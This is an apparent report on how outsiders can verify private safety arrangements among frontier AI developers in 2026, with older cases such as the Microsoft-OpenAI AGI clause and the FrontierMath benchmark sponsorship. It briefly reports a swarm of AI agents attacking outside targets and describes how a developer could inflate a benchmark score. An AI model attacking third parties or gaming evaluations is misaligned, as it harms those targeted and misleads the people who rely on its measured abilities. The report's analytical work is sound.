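# Verifying Private Commitments Made Among Frontier AI Developers Before Public Announcements

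## Public commitments, private arrangements and what verifying them involves

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Since 2023 they have made public commitments, which are safety promises announced to everyone. Some of them have also discussed safety with one another in private, and one group has signed an agreement and announced its scope without publishing the text. When a private arrangement comes before a public promise, the promise may mean more or less than its wording suggests. Outsiders then have to establish whether an agreement exists, what its terms are and whether the companies keep to it.

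On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which committed the company "unilaterally" to embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a developer's systems and staff. *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's repost of an Axios article, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed within hours. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that he also said OpenAI would adopt the same measure.

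Several histories would fit those two statements. Altman may have read the essay and made up his mind the same day. The companies may have discussed evaluators beforehand, so that each knew roughly what the other would do. Or they may have signed terms that set the number of evaluators, their start date, and the events that would allow either company to dismiss them. The public cannot tell from the announcements which of these happened. Amodei's word "unilaterally" does not help much, because a company can bind itself without waiting for a rival and still have told the rival in advance. Safety talks between the companies were under way by then. No signed confidential agreement to slow development has come to light, although a lawsuit covered in AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) alleges that the companies made one.

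Timing is weak evidence too. Ya Libnan reported that all the leading labs called for limits on AI within hours of each other on 30 November 2026, but that day was the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, which gave them all the same reason to speak. Their proposals also differed. Amodei wanted, among other things, a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to build the next one, while Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. Competition lawyers call similar behaviour by rivals "parallel conduct", which may or may not result from an agreement.

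AI developers began making joint commitments only recently. Leading companies made voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, began work the same month. At the Bletchley summit in Britain later that year, four developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release, but three of them had reportedly not done so by the following April, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Sixteen companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May 2024, and more had joined by February 2025. The newest joint commitment is the White House Accord of 29 September 2026, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight that six companies signed with President Trump (Mascellino, *Trump,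 Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Sixteen companies cannot adopt the same text on one day unless someone has circulated drafts, so a private stage before a public commitment is ordinary. It is harder to establish whether the published text contains everything the companies agreed.

### The terms

No fixed list of frontier developers exists. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024) gives the Seoul definition of frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, a threshold that shifts as those models improve. Membership of the joint bodies varies accordingly. Meserole (2026), the executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, told a subcommittee hearing in June 2026 that its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Accord's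 signatories are SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Only four companies appear on both lists. A company outside an arrangement is in much the same position as the public when trying to verify it.

A private arrangement is any discussion, understanding or contract between developers whose content is not public. A prior agreement is a private understanding or contract, not just a discussion, that the parties reached before the public commitment it relates to.

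A side term is an undisclosed condition, definition or exception that changes what a public commitment requires. Amodei described evaluators who would assess "not just completed AI models but training pipelines and processes". Suppose two developers both announced such evaluators but had privately defined "access" as access to finished models. Both could keep their private agreement while the public believed that evaluators were monitoring the training runs. An exit condition is a side term that releases a party from its promise when a stated event occurs, such as a competitor outside the arrangement releasing a stronger model. Side terms can also make a promise stricter than it looks, for example by adding a penalty for leaving.

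### Talks, understandings and contracts

In talks, the parties exchange information or views without promising anything. Talks leave little evidence beyond calendar entries, messages, participants' memories and an occasional remark to a journalist. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* noted that Altman had hinted in a Fortune interview at private conversations with other AI leaders. A remark like that is decent evidence that the conversations took place, but it gives almost no information about their content.

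An understanding exists when each party expects the other to act in a certain way and plans on that footing, without a signed text. Its best traces lie inside the companies. An internal schedule that postpones a training run, and that would make commercial sense only if a rival postponed one as well, is more telling than any record of a meeting. Talks can turn into an understanding without anyone marking the moment, and the participants themselves may disagree about whether it happened. (One executive leaves the room thinking that the other has given his word; the other thinks that he has described his plans.)

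A contract leaves the most behind: drafts, lawyers' comments, signatures, board approvals, and a copy in the files of each party. The clearest documented example among frontier developers concerns the exchange of safety information. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a text that all the member firms signed, after about a year in which their experts and counsel worked out its scope and the legal protections it needed. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* dates the signing to March 2025. The agreement covers three kinds of information:

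- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get round a model's safeguards);
- threats, such as people trying to gain unauthorised access to a model;
- capabilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as help with biological weapons.

Members share this information only with one another. The Forum announced all of that, but its announcement covers only scope and leaves out the key clauses on what a member must do, when it may refuse and how it may leave.

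A signature also doesn't prove that a company has committed to much. Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* describes the agreement as "voluntary" and says it "enables" its signatories to share. If the clauses match that description, a member can share nothing without breaking a promise. An unwritten understanding between two chief executives who expect to deal with each other for years could constrain them more than such an agreement. The distinction between talks, understandings and contracts therefore helps identify what evidence to look for, but it is only a rough guide to how firmly the parties have bound themselves.

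### Three questions and three audiences

Verifying a private commitment means establishing whether the parties made an agreement, what its terms are and whether they keep them. Answering one of these questions can leave the others open. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, confirmed in September 2026 that his company was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety but gave no details, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). His statement established that the companies were holding talks, but the content of those talks remained unknown.

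Outsiders can likewise see a developer's conduct without seeing the standard for judging it. Amodei reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. An outsider can compare that with his September essay, but not with the terms of any private agreement, if one exists.

Verifying performance usually requires knowing the content of the promise. After officials met the signatories of the White House Accord in early December 2026, the White House said that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and had committed to "minimum internal standards" by 31 January 2027, as Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported. Once the first date has passed, anyone can ask each company for the name of its auditor. Outsiders cannot check the second promise until somebody publishes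 the standards. The companies only "will aim" to meet a third deadline, for a meeting of an independent board committee, so a company that misses it can still claim to have kept its commitment.

Some promises are hard for outsiders to check even when their full text is public. A columnist for The New Indian Express points out in *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* that a data centre training its own successor looks exactly like one answering questions about recipes when seen from outside. This difficulty matters most for pacing, the deliberate slowing of capability growth so that safety work can keep up.

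The answers also depend on who is asking. The parties know the terms, but not necessarily whether the others are keeping them. A developer may have a contract with a rival and still be unable to see the rival's training runs. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable, and this would be as useful to rivals as to anyone else. Regulators can often demand documents and keep them confidential. The public, which here includes customers, investors, legislators and competitors outside the arrangement, has only what the parties and regulators release, plus leaks.

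The White House's voluntary framework for testing frontier models is a well-documented case of terms that insiders could read but the public could not, although it links a government to developers rather than developers to each other. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reported that the White House completed the framework in August 2026 and declined to disclose its contents or who had seen it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on the draft, according to the Croatian outlet tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, which relays Axios. The criteria for deciding which models fall under the framework were to go only to developers and researchers who needed them. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found the text still unpublished in September.

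| Arrangement | The parties | Regulators and officials | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement, March 2025 | Full text | What members hand over or an authority compels | Existence, signatories and scope |
| Safety talks among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, 2026 | What each side said | What the companies choose to tell them or an authority compels | Existence, but no details |
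| White House testing framework, August 2026 | Three developers commented on the draft | Full text | Existence and a partial outline in the press (as of September 2026) |
| Secret side letter between two developers (hypothetical) | Full text | Nothing, until someone asks or leaks | Nothing |

### Why developers might agree in private first

The most obvious motive is fear of losing ground by moving alone. Huamani and Chan (2026) observe in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the leading companies could in theory slow down whenever they liked. But competition drives much of their progress, so their proposals depend on mutual action. The New Indian Express column summarises a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models such a race between two players. In one region of the model, which the preprint calls Trust, both players would rather pause, but each fears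 being the only one to do so.

An invented example shows how private talks can change a developer's decision. A developer gets 3 points if both it and its rival slow down, 2 if both race, 0 if it slows alone and 2.5 if it races alone. If it thinks its rival will slow with probability *p*, it expects 3*p* from slowing and 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from racing. Slowing is the better choice only when *p* is above 0.8, so talks that raise *p* from 0.6 to 0.9 change the decision without a contract. If racing alone gave 4 points instead of 2.5, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and reassurance would not help. The developers would then need an agreement with a penalty and a way to detect breaches. Whether talks are enough or a contract is needed therefore depends on how much a developer gains by defecting, which outsiders rarely know.

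Ya Libnan reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks, which suggests that the fear does not always stop a developer from accepting a disadvantage on its own.

Developers may also keep commitments private to protect trade secrets. Terms that limit the pace of development might have to mention training schedules, computing power or the abilities of unreleased models, all of which competitors would like to know. Security is another reason, since a published list of working jailbreaks would help attackers before it helped anyone else. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) argues for clearer frameworks and protections so that companies have an incentive to share such information responsibly. Privacy also lets negotiators speak candidly. They can propose a concession and withdraw it the next day, which is harder in front of investors and reporters.

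These reasons justify different amounts of secrecy. The need for candour is a reason to keep the discussions private, but it has little to do with the resulting terms. Fear of moving alone mostly stops being a reason once both companies have announced. Trade secrets and security can justify removing figures and technical details from a published text for much longer. None of the four is, by itself, a good reason to conceal that a public promise has an exit condition.

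Companies that worry about competition law also have a reason to write little down. According to InfoCom, lawyers have warned that coordination among the big labs could count as restricting output.

### Why outsiders object

The basic complaint is that nobody can test a promise whose conditions are unknown. Suppose a developer announces that it will host embedded evaluators, then sends them away six months later. It has broken its promise if there was no exit condition, but if a secret one applied, it has kept its agreement with its rival and misled everyone else. If the evaluators stay, an observer still learns little, because the event that would release the developer may not have happened yet.

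A coalition of 28 organisations led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) made a related case against the unpublished White House framework. In its letter of 9 September 2026, the coalition accepts that the government may have legitimate confidentiality or national security reasons to withhold some portions, but asks for the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. Part of the argument rests on a government's duty to account for itself to citizens, which private companies do not owe the public in the same form. The coalition also warns that a framework shared only with the largest companies may distort the market and entrench their models. Confidential terms among those companies could have the same effects, because smaller developers would have to compete without knowing them.

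According to InfoCom, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, argued that the leading labs' calls for stricter safety could help them keep their lead by letting them set the rules for everyone else. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and remarks that the company proposing the slowdown is currently winning the race. Publishing the terms of an agreement would partly address Gomez's concern, because competitors could see whether it restrains the signatories or mainly burdens everyone else. It would not address Karpf's objection to who is in charge.

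## The private talks that preceded the September 2026 announcements

The talks among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google grew out of a public proposal. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, published an essay on X calling for a US-led standards body for frontier AI. The post embedded in ETV Bharat's Hindi report (2026) is dated 14 July 2026. He modeled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulator of American brokers and investment firms. It would test the most powerful models before release, under government oversight. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), Hassabis expected it to need substantial money, mostly from industry, to hire good technical staff and pay for computing power.

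Two days later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared Hassabis's plan with those of his two main rivals. Hassabis wanted to begin with voluntary reviews, which could later become a condition of market access. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency, like the one for aviation, that could block releases from its first day. Sam Altman of OpenAI preferred an international forum modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. In mid-July, then, the three companies publicly disagreed about who should have final authority. By September they were reportedly working on a single plan, which looked most like Hassabis's. The public saw very little of how they moved from three plans to one.

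An employees' letter called "Pacing the Frontier" also appeared in July, and Amodei later linked to it in his essay. In an August post on X, which The Code has archived, he said Anthropic would prefer to carry out the letter by slowing the very best models and leaving developers that are catching up unconstrained. When Altman wrote in September that "we need to pace the frontier", the phrase had been in circulation for weeks, so the shared wording is not a sign of private coordination.

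Nobody has given an exact start date for the talks. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told CNBC that discussions had been under way since Hassabis released his proposal. Unnamed sources in a CNN report carried by Scripps News called the July essay the catalyst. If the companies began at once, they had been talking for 60 days when Amodei published, but they may have started much later.

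Public hints of the talks appeared in early September. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, wrote in a blog post that the company would work with others on voluntary standards "with or without government support". Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that OpenAI had been talking to "some external organizations" about concrete standards and would have more to share in the coming months, but he did not name a rival. In hindsight, both men were describing talks already in progress, though at the time their remarks could pass for ordinary lobbying.

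### Amodei's essay and the replies

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday 12 September. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, quoted the essay about an hour later and wrote "Dario is right", Altman replied at 12:30 p.m., and Hassabis replied at 7 p.m.

Amodei set out three steps, which he said companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

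1. Embedded evaluators. They check whether each frontier developer follows its safety practices and commitments, and report incidents.
2. Democratic coordination. Frontier companies in democratic countries set common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Global coordination. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible.

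Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Amodei called on governments to require other frontier companies to do the same. He said some useful forms of coordination on pace are "legally challenging" and would need government support. He does not use "pacing" to mean halting training.

He attributes the plan to his own change of mind, for which he gives two reasons. AI systems had been speeding up the development of their successors since roughly the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets in what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. He mentions no talks with rivals in his reasons or in his outline of the steps, where he describes coordination on common standards as something companies ought to do. If the later accounts are right, his own company had by then spent weeks discussing a body that would write such standards. The omission did not make the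 outline false, but a reader who took the second step for a new idea would have underestimated how far the discussions had progressed.

No evidence has surfaced that Amodei shared a draft of his essay with any of his rivals before publishing it. The best argument that he did is that Altman responded in two and a half hours, which is not long for a company to decide to give outsiders the same access as employees. But Altman's post gave no start date, number of evaluators or name of an assessor, and promised "more to share soon". A chief executive could read the 3,800-word essay and write a post with that little detail in the time available. Altman's own explanation was that pacing had been a main topic of discussion within OpenAI "in recent weeks".

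Altman told Fortune, in an interview given on the Friday and released on the Saturday, that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. His hint about private conversations with other AI leaders, which Business Today noted, may come from the same interview. If it does, he was already thinking along similar lines and talking to his counterparts a day before the essay appeared. The timing does not show whether he reached that position alone or knew what was coming.

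The replies were also less united than headlines suggested. Altman accepted one concrete measure. Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work, and he committed Google to nothing. In a second post, which ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reproduces, he tied the essay to his own proposal for a standards body. Musk soon qualified his support. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports him saying that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold new capabilities back from deployment. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that he also reshared a July interview in which he had proposed that competitors review one another's models before release.

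Companies that had negotiated a joint statement would probably have produced something tidier. This counts against a common script, but has less bearing on whether the others knew in advance that an essay was coming. Musk's endorsement is further complicated by a business relationship. IBTimes Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* points out that Anthropic is a major customer for his data-centre capacity, so the two companies presumably had regular contact unrelated to the safety talks.

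### How the talks became public

Journalists disclosed the talks before the companies did. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* cited people familiar with the matter, who said the discussions began before Amodei's essay. CNN's sources agreed and said the talks also predated the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had left a few days earlier with a public warning about the industry. The three companies declined to comment to CNN or did not respond.

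On Tuesday 15 September, Lehane confirmed the contacts at a briefing in Washington. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) is a dated reprint of the Bloomberg story, which NDTV Profit also carried as *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. In the NDTV Profit version, Lehane said that OpenAI had been engaging with the other two companies for several weeks. He cited the airline industry as a precedent for competitors helping one another on safety. He was speaking three days after the essay, so "several weeks" puts the start of the contacts before it. That timing no longer depends on anonymous sources, but it still depends on OpenAI's account alone. Spokespeople for Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not respond to Bloomberg.

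OpenAI went a little further that day, saying it was working with the other two on an idea from Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times. The statement identified the subject of the talks but none of the terms under discussion.

Some of the coverage went further than Lehane had. Kitson (2026) cites Bloomberg's report that the companies were working together, but the article is headlined *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*. "Agree" could mean only that the companies were willing. Still, anyone who later searches for proof of a prior agreement will find that headline, which adds no evidence to Lehane's remark.

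Lehane's statement that the three companies needed no antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety is another clue to what the talks covered. Amodei thought that some limits on pace would need government support. The two positions are consistent if the talks covered standards and testing but not the speed of development. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* attributes much the same reading to Bloomberg, reporting that the discussions appeared to concern cooperation on safety and not a broader agreement to slow or halt development. This inference is plausible, but Lehane's legal view of what needs a waiver is much weaker evidence of what was discussed than an agenda would be.

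### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

A more definite plan emerged on 24 September, when The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies meant to create a standards body on their own, without government oversight, and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Many outlets repeated the story, but their accounts rely on the same anonymous sources, so they count as one piece of evidence. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) states that The Next Web had not verified the story.

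According to 李's Chinese report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, SAFA would support third-party testing before a model's release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and set up a way to accredit independent auditors. It would also spell out how the companies should carry out the voluntary safety promises they had already made.

Any standards SAFA sets would directly affect what a public commitment means. For instance, Amodei and Altman both promised evaluators "employee-like access", and if SAFA published a definition of that phrase, both promises would be easier to check. If it circulated the definition only among its members, the definition would be a side term. None of the reports indicates whether SAFA would publish its standards.

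The working group had also not settled who could join. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to face evaluation in the first round, 李 reports, though SAFA's standards could apply to them once their models crossed a capability threshold, and SAFA itself would write the criteria. Nor had the group decided whether SAFA should run its own tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, already does some of this work, but some in the group doubted that it had the resources to keep up. Stan notes that nobody had specified SAFA's enforcement powers. FINRA can discipline the brokers it oversees, and a voluntary body that could only ask members in writing to comply would be much weaker, even if it were modeled on FINRA.

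The group had already discussed candidates for the leading posts, including Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. The group had not yet contacted some of the people on its list. Beth Barnes, who founded and runs the evaluation non-profit METR, was a possible scientific adviser. Amodei had named METR as an example of an embedded evaluator, so the head of one likely assessor might have advised the body that accredits assessors.

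If the report is accurate, the three companies had probably reached an understanding by late September that they would create the body, since companies that discuss who should run an organisation have usually gone beyond exchanging views. But this understanding would be about an institution, and it came to light after the announcements of 12 September, so it cannot show what the companies had settled before them.

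The White House reportedly helped keep this stage private. The companies had first wanted a body with federal oversight, as Hassabis had proposed, and officials had drafted an executive order. According to Stan, the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李 links the stall to opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to reach an industry consensus before the government did any more. If so, officials had asked the competitors to agree beforehand, which makes their secrecy weaker evidence of bad intent. The claim rests on unnamed sources, and no written request has appeared.

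Business Today adds that Altman reportedly told his staff the body would have to be created without relying on the US government to lead. Lehane put this more gently in his blog post, writing that industry standards would "complement — not replace" mandatory federal safeguards. Between July and September, then, federal oversight changed from part of the design to something the companies would welcome later.

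By early December 2026 no launch, charter, member list or chief executive for SAFA had come to light, though the reported target date had not yet passed. Other arrangements were taking over parts of its work. All three companies had signed the White House Accord, and Reuters reported that its signatories agreed in December to hire external auditors by the end of the month. Unless SAFA started within weeks, the companies would be choosing auditors before it could accredit any. In November Anthropic and OpenAI also signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security", whose signatories agreed to develop and follow common technical standards. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google did not sign, so the three companies were not acting together on standards outside SAFA.

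### The doubts of outsiders and the companies' answers

The sharpest attack came from Cohere's Aidan Gomez. In a blog post of 13 September he accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He did not dispute the need for guardrails, only who gets to write them. He has an obvious commercial interest, but the reported plan for SAFA gave him some support, since three large companies would draft the criteria that could later apply to everyone else. (Cohere put its name to the Paris call alongside Anthropic and OpenAI two months later, which fits his claim that he objected to the process and not to standards as such.)

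Amodei had answered a version of this charge in August. In the archived post, he said that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow the frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. His example was SB 53, a California law Anthropic supported, which exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. The reported first round of SAFA evaluations would have been similarly narrow. But a small developer could avoid the tests for now and still have no say over the rules it would face on reaching the frontier. Amodei's answer covers the burden of the rules but does not address Gomez's point about who writes them.

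House Speaker Mike Johnson doubted that the companies could agree. "There's no consensus among them," he told CNN on Sunday 13 September, adding that AI leaders should meet at once to work out standards with the government. By then three of the companies had reportedly been meeting for weeks. Johnson either did not know about these talks or considered them insignificant. His remark is some evidence that the three had not finalized an agreement, but he was not part of the talks and was describing the whole industry, including Meta, which holds that each company should answer for the safety of its own products. Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the standards body in a phone call that summer.

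David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that this was a bid for "regulatory capture" or an election-season manoeuvre. His test is hard to pass because a company that slows alone may lose ground to the others, and one that first arranges with its rivals to slow together invites Gomez's charge.

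Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom, and he is willing to assume that Amodei's concern is genuine. He still distrusts the proposed remedy because Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and has been promoting an enormous potential market to investors. According to 李, a former participant in the Frontier Model Forum's work raised a more mundane worry that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by setting up a new institution, which may not solve the problem.

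Lehane argued for acting anyway because AI had entered "a different phase". He thought every option should be considered, including voluntary measures outside government as an immediate step. His argument supports talking to rivals quickly but doesn't justify withholding the results.

### What the evidence supports

The evidence for this history is uneven. The table grades the main claims by the best evidence for each.

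| Claim | Best evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis proposed a standards body in July | His essay on X | Published text |
| Anthropic promised embedded evaluators and OpenAI said it would match them | Essay by Amodei; Altman's post | Published text |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were in contact about safety before 12 September | Lehane, in NDTV Profit | Named official of one company |
| The talks followed from Hassabis's proposal | OpenAI spokesperson, in Hindustan Times; sources in Scripps News | Unnamed spokesperson and unnamed sources |
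| The White House asked the companies to agree first | Sources relayed by 李 | Unnamed sources |
| SAFA would define how companies carry out earlier promises | Sources relayed by 李 | Unnamed sources |
| The talks left limits on pace alone | Lehane's view that no waiver was needed | Inference |
| Rivals saw Amodei's essay in draft | The speed of Altman's reply | Weak inference |
| The talks shaped the announcements of 12 September | Timing and overlapping subjects | Inference |

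The participants and the terms under discussion remain unknown. Newsbeast's *Συναγερμός για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* noted after Lehane's briefing that the companies had published no joint text on the scope, length or aims of their talks, and that it was unclear whether they had discussed a joint pause or a timetable for slowing down.

No signed agreement from the talks has surfaced, even with a lawsuit alleging an illegal one. The companies may not have needed one. Lawfare quotes a leading developer's public statement that it would expect to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. Public statements like this let rivals adjust their plans to one another without meeting privately.

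The weakest part of this account is the link between the talks and the wording of the announcements. The talks and Amodei's second step both concerned common safety standards. In September he described that step as frontier companies coordinating with one another, but in November he described it as democratic governments and industry working together to govern the pace of AI. He did not mention the change, which could reflect legal caution, the White House Accord or just a shorter description.

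Anthropic and OpenAI both made the same promise about embedded evaluators on 12 September, but no account of the talks lists these evaluators among the subjects discussed. The companies may still have discussed them, since embedded evaluators are similar to accredited auditors. A copy of the essay in a rival's files, dated before 12 September, would show that the rival knew in advance what would be announced.

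## Earlier cases in which undisclosed terms lay behind a public statement

Outsiders have very little to read about the 2026 talks. They have more to read about four older disputes, including a contract that became public in court and an apology from one of the parties. These disputes concerned private terms, real or alleged, between OpenAI and Microsoft, between OpenAI and the organisation that built a test for its models, between several developers and the British government, and between Anthropic and people who had spoken with its leaders. None of them involved rival developers secretly agreeing to slow down.

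### Microsoft, OpenAI and the definition of AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When Microsoft invested in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) traced the resulting clause through OpenAI's web pages. Under the clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. The public could see that a lot of money depended on the meaning of AGI, and the charter's definition was the only one available.

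*Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, a repost of an item from The Verge, reports that the definition in the companies' 2019 contract closely follows the public one in OpenAI's charter. The contract became an exhibit in the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. But the two companies made another agreement in 2023, which they did not disclose. The Information described its terms in December 2024, using documents OpenAI had distributed to investors. In the passage Willison quotes, AGI would arrive only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* summarises the same report as a two-part test, in which the systems must also outperform people at most commercially valuable work.

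A system could easily meet one definition but not the other. Suppose OpenAI built a system that did most jobs better than people, and three competitors released equally good ones a month later. Prices would fall, and OpenAI might never earn $100 billion from its system. OpenAI could then truthfully announce AGI under its charter while Microsoft kept all its rights.

The private test also left room for argument because it depended on the "ability" to generate profits, which someone had to forecast. According to The Decoder, OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so any earlier declaration would have relied on a projection. Fortune (2025) reports that until October 2025 OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. OpenAI would therefore have made the forecast while standing to gain from a high one. Microsoft reportedly worried about a premature declaration,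 according to Fortune.

The profit test can reasonably be defended, but that defence does little to justify hiding it while the charter still gave everyone else a different definition of AGI. Contracts often give ordinary words special meanings, and nobody had promised that this contract would use the charter's definition. As Willison points out, an agreement that depends on knowing when AGI has arrived needs something more concrete than the charter's phrase.

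The companies addressed only part of the problem. In October 2025, OpenAI published a summary of a new agreement under which an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft's rights to models and products would now run through 2032 and include models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first, and the revenue share would last until the panel verified AGI. OpenAI could therefore no longer trigger these changes alone, and less depended on a declaration of AGI. The summary did not define AGI, name the panel's members or explain who would choose them. It mentioned limits on computing power for some of Microsoft's own AGI work but again gave no figures.

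In February 2026 the companies said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it had not changed. The statement confirmed that a definition existed but did not include it.

The clause seems to have ended two months later. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence would become non-exclusive and that OpenAI's revenue-share payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and subject to a total cap. The announcement does not mention AGI. The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) and Willison both take the wording to mean that the AGI condition is gone. They are probably right, but readers again had only OpenAI's summary of the terms.

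One paragraph published in 2023, stating the definition and who would apply it, would have prevented most of the confusion. Commercial sensitivity is a weak objection, since OpenAI had already put the profit figure in documents for its investors.

### FrontierMath and its undisclosed sponsor

Epoch AI evaluates models that other organisations develop. In November 2024 it announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of new, unpublished mathematics problems. Keeping the problems unpublished matters because a model trained on a problem may simply reproduce the answer. According to *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025), Epoch put the scores of models such as GPT-4 and Gemini below 2%. In December OpenAI demonstrated a new model, o3, that scored slightly above 25%.

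OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms:

- OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owned them.
- It had access to the problems and their solutions, apart from a holdout set of 50 whose solutions it would not receive.
- Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share questions and answers with anyone else.
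- Epoch also needed permission before it could disclose OpenAI's involvement to the public.

Epoch asked for permission to disclose its partnership with OpenAI before the November announcement, but received it only ahead of the o3 announcement. It then updated its paper and announced the partnership, but did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them. In January 2025 an Epoch contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that contributing mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's involvement. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and acknowledged that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions. He added that there was a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not use them in training, and Epoch later published a fuller statement.

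Meyer writes that OpenAI "apparently instructed" Epoch to tell nobody. Epoch describes a less sinister arrangement, a clause requiring OpenAI's permission, but the effect on the public was the same during the weeks when OpenAI withheld it. Epoch was also partly responsible for the mathematicians' ignorance. It conceded that it had always been free to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, and that it should have done so more systematically.

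OpenAI had not answered Meyer's question about whether it used its access when training o3. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the public presentation of the model "manipulative and disgraceful" and demanded to know whether OpenAI had trained on the material directly or indirectly. Access gave OpenAI an opportunity to inflate the score, but is not evidence that it did so. Readers in December could not have known to ask whether OpenAI had used such access.

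Marcus's word "indirectly" points to a gap in the oral promise. A developer could keep every problem out of its training data and still test dozens of experimental versions of a model on the benchmark, then keep whichever scored best. That score would overstate the model's ability. Without a written agreement, OpenAI and Epoch could disagree in good faith about whether the promise forbade this, and neither could show what they had agreed.

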